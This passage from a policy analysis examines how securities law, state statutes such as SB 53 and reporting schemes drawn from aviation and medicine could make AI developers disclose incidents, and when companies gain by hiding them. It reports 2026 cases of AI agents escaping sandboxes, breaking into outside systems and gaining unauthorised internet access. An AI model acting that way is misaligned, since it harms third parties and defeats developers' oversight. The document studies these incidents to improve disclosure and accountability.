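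Section 11 liability gave Anthropic a strong reason to correct the S-1 before the sale. If Anthropic had left "may imminently meet" in the final version after deciding that it had met the threshold, it would have described a present fact as a future possibility. It is unclear whether this liability, METR's review or new internal evidence prompted the change.

### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

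Alphabet and Meta file the same regular reports as Anthropic, but an incident has to be much larger to matter to their investors. Accountants often provisionally treat an error below 5 per cent of profit as immaterial, though the SEC has warned them not to rely on that threshold alone. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so 5 per cent would be $5 billion. An escape that cost $50 million would be 0.05 per cent of Alphabet's profit, but 25 per cent of the profit of a listed developer that earned $200 million.

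Alphabet cannot rely only on an AI incident's financial cost when deciding whether to disclose it. The Google+ ruling was based on the importance of users' trust. By that reasoning, the company might have to tell investors if Gemini repeatedly broke into customers' systems, even if the repairs were cheap.

Section 11 matters less to companies that listed long ago, because their investors mostly trade existing shares with one another. But it applies whenever such a company sells new registered shares or bonds to the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI, and Section 11 liability would apply to any registered securities it sold for this purpose.

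SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Any shares SpaceX sells under its own registration statement carry Section 11 liability too. Because SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service, an incident at xAI matters for that liability only if it is significant to the whole group. Ortutay reports that SpaceX's risk section was 38 pages long, compared with 93 for Anthropic's.

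OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026, so it had no IPO registration statement for investors to sue over and was not subject to the four-business-day rule. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than an SEC filing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Fraud law covers OpenAI's share sales even though the company is private. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, another private company, which had exaggerated what its blood tests could do. But buyers of private shares cannot rely on the presumption that a market price reflects public information, so each would normally have to show that a false statement influenced the purchase. Large investors can demand incident records before they pay, but what they learn usually stays confidential.

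### Dangerous events that cost shareholders little

If a company's model attacks someone else's system, the attack probably does not fall under Item 1.05, the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents. The rule covers systems "owned or used by" the company, but the SEC's definition includes only those that handle the company's information in support of its operations, such as a rented cloud server. The victim's server probably does not meet that definition, even if a lawyer could argue that an agent controlling the server is using it. A victim that is a listed company may have to report the attack, but only if the attack is material to the victim's own investors.

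A lawsuit over the attack might not appear in the developer's regular reports either. SEC rules generally let a company leave out a claim for damages of less than 10 per cent of its current assets. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. If all of that counts as current assets, Anthropic could leave out a $13 billion claim unless another rule required disclosure.

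The more basic problem is that public harm is material only if it affects the value of the shares. Suppose an escape reveals a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage and bankrupt the developer. The expected harm to the public is $20 billion. If the developer is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, its shareholders' expected loss is $1.75 billion, or 0.1 per cent of its value. Share prices often move by more than that in a day. The calculation leaves out most of the damage because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

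The gap between what is dangerous and what securities law requires a company to disclose is smaller for a company that sells itself on safety. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers this way, so it could lose more sales over an escape than a rival that never made safety a selling point. Materiality also covers good news. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 describes the use of AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Crossing the threshold for accelerated research is a warning under the company's safety policy, but investors may welcome it as a sign of faster growth. In both cases, the public learns about a danger because it affects the company's revenue. An escape could still be dangerous if neither customers nor investors cared about it, and securities law might never require the company to disclose it.

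In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering the risks its products pose to everyone else. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law already requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and requires the company to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than their results.

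The people affected cannot enforce that balance. In a listed Delaware company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce it. Shareholders would also struggle to change the company by voting, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board.

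## Why companies report or hide, and how hidden incidents come out

If neither shareholders nor the public can force a company to disclose an incident, its decision depends largely on what it expects to lose by hiding it.

### When reporting is cheaper

Let L be the cost of disclosing an incident, including lost customers, lawsuits and any fine for the incident itself. Let p be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it. A company that reports pays L. A company that hides the incident pays L + F if somebody finds out and nothing if nobody does, so its expected cost is p(L + F). Reporting is cheaper when

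L < p(L + F), or equivalently F > L(1 − p)/p

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $100 million, and a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of coming out. For hiding to cost more on average than disclosing, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed $100 million × 0.8/0.2, or $400 million, on top of the $100 million the company would bear once the incident came out.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed to make reporting a $100 million incident cheaper |
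|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 90% | $11 million |
| 99% | $1 million |

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so even a company with a 90 per cent chance of being exposed would save money by reporting only if disclosure cost it less than $9 million. Representative Moran's federal bill sets a penalty of up to $2 million a day, so a company that stayed silent for 200 days could be fined $400 million.

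When no law requires a report, F is zero, and a company loses less by staying silent unless exposure is certain. Most developers were in that position during the escapes of 2026. OpenAI had little to gain from silence by the time it traced the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called the police. Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain this way, since at least two of its first three victims had noticed nothing. The model leaves out whatever persuaded Anthropic to disclose, which may have included the company's reputation for safety.

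It also leaves out the executives who decide whether to disclose. An executive may benefit from staying silent if a bonus or share sale is due next month, and may have left the company by the time anyone finds out. But an executive, unlike a company, can go to prison.

The model also doesn't account for one discovery leading to another. If a developer hides 80 incidents, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of coming out, the chance that at least one comes out is about 98 per cent. If that one prompts a prosecutor to subpoena the records of the others, all 80 may come out.

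Finally, a penalty deters a company from hiding an incident only if someone there weighs it against the benefit of hiding. Cruise had already sent NHTSA the full video, so exposure was almost certain and leaving the dragging out of its reports made no financial sense. A larger fine might have led Cruise to check its reports more carefully, but it could not have deterred a paralegal who did not know that his report was wrong.

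### How liability can discourage monitoring

A company can also reduce the chance of exposure by not looking for incidents. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can encourage this. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a company that has five violations when it does not monitor its staff. Each has a one-in-five chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one fine. Monitoring would reduce the violations to three but raise the chance of detecting each to one in two, so it would expect to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring.

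Raising the fine discourages monitoring even more. Monitoring would add $500,000 to the company's expected fines if each fine were $1 million, and $50 million if each were $100 million. The result depends on how many violations monitoring prevents and how much it raises the chance of detection. If it cut the violations to two and raised the chance of detection only to one in three, the company would expect to pay two-thirds of a fine and might decide to monitor.

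Monitoring deters employees because they fear punishment, but the threat of punishment may not deter an AI agent. Engineers can still use what they learn from monitoring to shut an agent down and fix its training, so the same calculation can apply to a developer.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that prevent violations from measures that make detection more likely. For an AI developer, a stronger sandbox mainly prevents escapes, while detailed logs mainly reveal them. Liability for every escape encourages the developer to build the sandbox but may also encourage it to keep fewer logs. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research that found companies may deliberately document less when they fear their records will end up in court.

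Very large penalties can have the same effect. Hamdani and Klement argue that professional firms may be less willing to look for misconduct if a penalty could destroy them, as a criminal case destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

Arlen and Kraakman would instead make the penalty depend on whether the company monitors, investigates and reports. A company that did none of these would face a very high penalty, while one that did all three would face a lower penalty that still covered the harm on average. If an incident did $10 million of damage and had a 50% chance of detection, the lower penalty would be $20 million.

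The main difficulty is that a court has to know what good monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a badly defined duty should produce some monitoring, while ordinary liability may produce none. A court could start with the federal guidance on control incidents, which recommends tamper-resistant logs.

### Lower penalties for companies that come forward

A government can also make reporting cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled a government that inspects people at random and fines the offenders it catches. In their model, an offender confesses if the fine for confessing is no higher than the fine for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the government catches one offender in five and fines each $100 million, offenders will confess as long as the fine for confessing is no more than $20 million.

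Offenders expect to pay $20 million whether or not they confess, so the discount does not make offending more attractive. The government saves money because it does not have to inspect companies that have confessed. If 100 out of 1,000 companies confess and the government inspects a fifth of the rest, it does 180 inspections instead of 200.

US sentencing guidelines have offered companies a discount of this kind since 1991. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the discount is too small to offset the greater risk of punishment that comes with reporting, especially for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. Crimes at listed companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. If companies had started catching and reporting crimes earlier, the crimes should have been shorter, although other changes could have hidden an improvement.

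Since 1999 federal prosecutors have offered a bigger reward, often agreeing not to seek convictions of companies that report and cooperate. Cruise received a deferred prosecution agreement even though it began cooperating only after it learned of the government's investigation. If companies can expect such leniency after getting caught, they have less reason to come forward first.

Asking for reports may help even if some companies lie. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) models a government that cannot adjust its penalties enough to make everyone honest. It finds that inviting reports still improves behaviour if the government punishes the lies it detects. California could apply this by asking every frontier developer each quarter whether it has lost control of a model. A developer that falsely answered "no" would risk a penalty it now avoids by saying nothing.

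### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the country had no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), people involved in near-collisions between aircraft had often failed to report them because they feared punishment. From 1968, the agency promised not to punish anyone involved in a near-collision that it learned of through a report, even if they had broken its rules.

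After the TWA crash, the FAA asked NASA to run a broader reporting system. The FAA expected its own enforcement role to discourage people from using the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The system opened in April 1976. NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* lists the four principles behind the system's design: voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

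Each form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, usually without keeping a copy. If the FAA learns of a reported violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits this protection to inadvertent violations that did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation on record from the previous five years, and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of when they knew, or should have known, about it. A pilot therefore cannot extend the deadline by carelessly failing to notice the mistake, whereas a developer might be able to under SB 53.

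Aviation safety reports to NASA grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Air traffic grew much less. By 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim.

An AI version of the aviation reporting system would need different limits. NASA has to pass accident reports to investigators and the FAA with names attached, so this kind of protection would not have helped Cruise with a crash that injured someone. It would suit an event like the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026. But the aviation rule protects individuals, who may go a whole career without a second violation. A developer that runs millions of tests could lose its protection for five years because of violations in a single week.

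Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a similar scheme, also run by NASA, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details about their models.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to check the agency that holds the reports. In 1981 the US government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA later cited a fall in reported near-collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, describes how a consumer group used a public-records request to get the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. Many of them had never reached the FAA's database. The agency raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from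 299 to 589 for 1984. Near-collisions had been increasing since the strike.

Nobody could carry out the same check on AI incidents in California, New York or Illinois, because all three states exempt developers' reports from public-records requests.

### Missing and late reports in medicine

Medicine offers better evidence for compulsory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that covered New York hospitals. Between 1998 and 2003, the state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 harmful events, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from New York over a similar period. The voluntary system concentrated on deaths and severe injuries, which probably explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of a 60-fold gap.

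But companies do not always report on time, even when the law requires it. Manufacturers of medical devices in the US generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied about 4.4 million first reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 per cent within 30 days of learning of the event, but took more than six months to file about 9 per cent. Another 15 per cent had missing or invalid dates, so their timing is unknown. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports.

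That study covered all kinds of medical devices. For AI devices, the bigger problem may be recognising that something has gone wrong. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues looked at AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports of harmful events or malfunctions, nearly all about a handful of products.

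The reporting system is poorly suited to finding out whether the other devices were safe. It is designed for devices that break or injure someone, but AI software can run normally and still perform badly on patients who differ from those in its training data. If the software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may never learn that there was an error to report.

### Victims and whistleblowers

Victims can, as Hugging Face did, expose an incident that a developer has missed or hidden, but many victims never notice. Those who do notice may not tell the government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent, and a government agency only 10 per cent.

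Collecting reports from many kinds of people helps uncover incidents. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA learns of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten other systems contribute, and air traffic staff sometimes add details to reports that someone else has filed.

Employees often know much more than victims. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month on their response.

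These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who read about an escape in a company chat channel would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations. If the escape broke no law and the company had no duty to report it, the general law might not protect the salesperson.

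SB 53 does not provide rewards for whistleblowers, but the SEC pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million in a case. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. If the SEC collected $100 million from a company that defrauded investors by concealing an escape, the employee who exposed the fraud could receive $10 million to $30 million. The SEC can pay only if the company broke securities law, so an employee who reveals an escape would not qualify for an award if the company had not misled investors about it.

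SEC rules also forbid companies, including private ones, to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done this. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if only to a manager.

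The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would fill some of the gaps. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. For example, it could protect an engineer who reported a lawful but dangerous test.

### Evaluators inside the labs

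Outside evaluators can find incidents that a company's own staff have missed, if the company gives them access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

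OpenAI announced a similar programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the outside scrutiny the companies face. Examiners work for the government and have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator whose agreement covers one subject may also have no reason to look at logs containing evidence of an incident outside that subject.

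The power to redact matters most when an evaluator finds something the company has not disclosed. The company could argue that the existence of an incident is itself confidential. The agreements would be more useful for exposing hidden incidents if they ruled out that argument and let evaluators report their findings to a regulator.

### Subpoenas and preserved logs

A subpoena can force a company to hand over text it has redacted. US companies cannot withhold business records by invoking the right against self-incrimination, which protects only people. Arlen and Kraakman describe how the government, investigating the securities firm Princeton Newport, obtained evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's documents and recordings of its traders' telephone calls. An AI developer's transcripts could reveal even more, because they can show each action an agent took and some of its written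 reasoning.

But a prosecutor has to suspect something before issuing a subpoena, and the records have to survive until then. US companies must generally preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation. Before that, they can often delete old logs on a routine schedule.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs might not have been enough to investigate Anthropic's earliest known break-in of 2026, which happened in January and came to light in August. Longer storage costs money and can threaten users' privacy, so it would make sense to keep the logs of dangerous tests for longer than those of ordinary conversations.

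### Three designs for AI incident reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety information with one another as well as report to governments. Two of its authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and several had worked at Google DeepMind. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), want both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim compare possible designs without recommending one for every purpose.

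| Design | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Why a developer would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Frontier developers | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | To receive other developers' safety information |
| Dixon and Frase | Developers with a legal duty, volunteers and the public | An independent outside body | The law requires some reports, and the public may report the incident anyway |
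| Wei and Heim | Whoever has useful information | A regulator for accountability, or a non-regulator for learning | To avoid a penalty for silence, or because the report is confidential |

Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, only developers that contribute information would receive any. They would share information about harms, near-misses and safety measures with one another, but give commercially sensitive details about how they train models only to governments. Access to other developers' information would partly make up for the drawbacks of reporting. Smaller developers would probably benefit most, since they can learn from the leaders' mistakes, while the leaders, whose reports matter most, would benefit least. Competing companies would also need to know what antitrust law allows them to share.

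Dixon and Frase's design does more to increase the chance of exposure, because the public could report an incident even if the developer didn't. They also want an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Such an agency could choose what to study if the law gave it the power to demand evidence, whereas outside investigators at OpenAI had to negotiate what they could study.

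Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need one system for learning from incidents and another for holding developers accountable. Developers could then report near-misses confidentially to one agency and serious harm to a regulator. But an event can change category after it is reported. An engineer might report on Monday that an agent had escaped without causing harm, then discover on Friday that it had shut down a hospital's computers. The law would have to specify whether Monday's report stayed protected. Aviation avoids much of this problem by not protecting reports of accidents, however early the pilot files them.

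### Using candid reports as evidence

California is using OpenAI's August report against the company, which shows why developers might want legal protection for such reports. Other developers may respond by publishing less, though it is too early to tell. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Survey answers may not match behaviour, and companies may act differently from physicians because they have more lawyers.

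One compromise is to keep a report's analysis out of lawsuits but not its facts. US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in lawsuits for damages, but generally lets them use its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could similarly let a developer explain candidly what its engineers should have done differently, while still letting victims use the logs to prove what happened. Like Moran's bill, it would need an exception for lies.

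Even complete protection from lawsuits may not persuade a developer to report an incident. Suppose disclosure would cost the developer $100 million: $60 million in lost customers, $30 million in private lawsuits and $10 million in government fines. If a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure adds a $1 million penalty to those costs, hiding it has an expected cost of $20.2 million. Reporting costs $90 million if the government waives its fines, and $60 million if the law also blocks the private lawsuits, so the developer still does better by hiding the incident. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the government keeps the report secret, so that the developer's customers don't find out.

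Secrecy would also leave the victims uninformed. Suppose the law made the developer warn them, and half of those warnings became public. Reporting would then cost $30 million on average, even if the victims could not sue, and hiding the incident would again be cheaper. With the victims informed, reporting would be worthwhile only if the penalty for hiding the incident rose from $1 million to more than $50 million.

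## Can disclosure duties govern frontier AI companies?

Even if every developer reported every incident honestly, somebody would still have to act on the reports. A disclosure law on its own lets a company run a dangerous test as long as it reports the test truthfully. Many supporters of disclosure accept this weakness because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules.

### The case for disclosure

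After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the group, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

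Outsiders know little about what developers do. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for explaining how they reduce their models' risks and 15 per cent for explaining the models' effects on society. A state cannot set a sensible standard for sandboxes without knowing how developers build them, but it can require developers to describe their sandboxes and penalise them for lying. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable.

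The group also drew on the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but spent decades telling the public the science was uncertain. In 1998 they settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues argue that earlier disclosure, with independent checks, could have prevented much of the harm and litigation.

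Disclosure can also work without a regulator. Customers can switch to a safer developer, insurers can charge a reckless developer higher premiums, and investors can sell its shares. Kolt and colleagues expect developers that are less careful to invest more in safety once outsiders can check their claims. But SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so these groups mostly have to judge a developer by its published framework and whatever else it chooses to reveal.

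The working group advised states to start with a narrow list of reportable events, because vague criteria can make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also suggested letting agencies widen the list as they learned more. California started with a narrow list in SB 53, but only its legislature can change the law's definitions.

### What disclosure cannot do

A developer that announced it would test an unreleased model's hacking skills without live monitoring, and then did so, would have deceived nobody. To stop the test, the state would have to prove what adequate monitoring is, which disclosure duties were supposed to make unnecessary.

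Developers can also promise less. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 was not yet law, so fear of liability under it cannot explain the change. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. They can still weaken a promise, though it is harder to do so quietly.

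The agency that receives a report may be unable to use it. Kolt and colleagues say it needs technical skill, secure computers, legal authority and enough independence to act impartially. California's emergency office has long experience with fires and earthquakes but cannot fine a developer under SB 53.

Even an agency with expertise and authority may wait too long. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the plane. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crash then killed 157 people.

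Incident reports come too late to limit some harms. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, a complete and truthful report 15 days later will not contain the virus. Reports of near-misses, which SB 53 mostly does not require, would help only with dangers that give some warning.

### Evidence from other disclosure laws

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of disclosure laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and concluded from studies in many fields that these laws usually fail. For example, only about 15 per cent of people who left investment seminars planning to change their retirement investments did so.

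Most of this evidence concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or cancer treatment. They may not read or understand the information. A regulator with trained staff is much better equipped to use an incident report. The criticism applies more to safety frameworks written for the general public, although journalists and watchdog groups can read those on the public's behalf.

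Two of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's other objections are more worrying for AI. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem and avoid the harder work of regulating conduct. Disclosure may also make companies feel entitled to behave worse. In an experiment on conflicts of interest, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and earned more if the guesses were high. They suggested about $20 on average when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. An AI developer that has warned everyone about escapes might feel freer to risk one, though nobody has tested this.

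The two sides also disagree about smoking. The California group thinks stronger warnings on cigarette packets would have changed more people's behaviour. Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the decline in smoking mainly to taxes, bans in public places and changing social attitudes. *Defending Disclosure*, a response in The Regulatory Review to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, argues that they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

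The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most famous of those cases. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required many American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. The law did not limit the releases, but between 1988 and 1999 reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 46 per cent.

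Investors seem to have contributed to the emissions cuts. James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Researchers dispute how much of the 46 per cent decline was real. Congress tightened air-pollution law in 1990, which would have reduced some emissions anyway. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later found that air monitors did not confirm some of the large reductions factories had reported. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories falling below the reporting threshold, which depended on how much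 of a chemical they used. A factory just below the threshold could drop out of the figures while still polluting, and SB 53's computing threshold has a similar weakness.

Mining offers better evidence for putting safety records in front of investors. Since 2010, listed companies that operate American mines have had to include safety violations in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues estimated that this reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, compared with mines whose owners were not subject to the rule. The government had already published the same records online, so simply making them more prominent seems to have made a difference. But federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year. AI developers face no equivalent inspections, so investors would rely on the company's own count of incidents.

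Disclosure can also change conduct for the worse. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, some surgeons and hospitals appear to have avoided the sickest patients. If a law required publishing how many times each developer's models escaped, a developer could lower its count by building better sandboxes or by skipping the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

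### Free speech and compelled reports

When a US state makes a company publish information, it compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. A state that dictates what a speaker says usually has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can. For commercial speech, such as advertising, a substantial interest is enough if the law directly advances it and is no broader than necessary. The easiest test to pass applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial".

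In 2024, a California social media law failed the hardest First Amendment test. The law required large platforms to report to the attorney general on how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a lower court should have blocked the disputed reporting requirements (Smith, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024). Deciding whether a post about election fraud is misinformation, for example, involves an opinion, which the state cannot easily force a company to reveal. In February 2025, California conceded that part of the law was unconstitutional (Courthouse News, *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case*, 2025).

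The same court's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws is a more useful guide for AI. Scott Wiener wrote one of those laws, SB 253, as well as SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. The risk assessments required predictions about uncertain events and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

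By that reasoning, SB 53's incident reporting rules are fairly secure against legal challenge, because the date of an escape and a plain statement of what happened are facts about the developer's own conduct. Its rules on catastrophic risk are more vulnerable, because developers have to predict what a model might do and explain how they would respond. California could answer that developers write their risk frameworks in their own words and already assess such risks for business reasons.

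Confidentiality may not protect those rules. The Ninth Circuit blocked another California law that required online businesses to assess risks to children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. The climate ruling is preliminary. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court has not yet decided whether the laws are constitutional and that either side can ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

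The first major test for AI disclosure is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He applied the middle test because the summaries could help customers compare models, but he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision on xAI's appeal by 28 November.

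### Secrecy and security

xAI also argued that the summaries would expose its trade secrets. This claim failed at the preliminary stage because xAI had not identified the secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer that could point to a particular training method would have a stronger case. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They have to explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

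Security is a better reason for secrecy. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so publishing it could help attackers before anyone has fixed the weakness. Bommasani and colleagues suggest describing risks publicly in general terms and telling the affected companies about specific weaknesses before publishing them.

Giving the details only to the government reduces the risk but does not remove it. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. The agency found no evidence that they took anything. A government collection of ways to defeat the leading AI models would be an equally attractive target.

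### Federal attempts to override state laws

State reporting laws also face opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to block it or Congress to override it.

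The FRONTIER Act, still in committee at the end of November 2026, would override state rules but could improve reporting, since most of the events it covers must be reported even if they cause no harm. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty, only voluntary reporting would remain. Whether states could still use general consumer law, as California has done against OpenAI, would also depend on the wording of any federal override.

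### Licensing, audits and liability

Governments have other ways to control dangerous technology, but all of them need information that developers hold.

| Instrument | What it adds to disclosure | What it still needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Power to forbid training or release in advance | Accurate test results |
| Mandatory audits | An outside check on the company's claims | Complete records and access to systems |
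| Duty of care | A duty to act carefully, whatever the company has promised | Evidence of what it did and knew |
| Strict liability | Compensation for harm even if the company was careful | Evidence that its model caused the harm |

Licensing does the most to prevent harm, because the government can refuse permission before anything goes wrong. But the government must decide how safe is safe enough, and if it sets the wrong standard, it may block a useful model or approve a dangerous one. Licensing also depends on honest applicants, as the FAA's experience with Boeing and MCAS shows.

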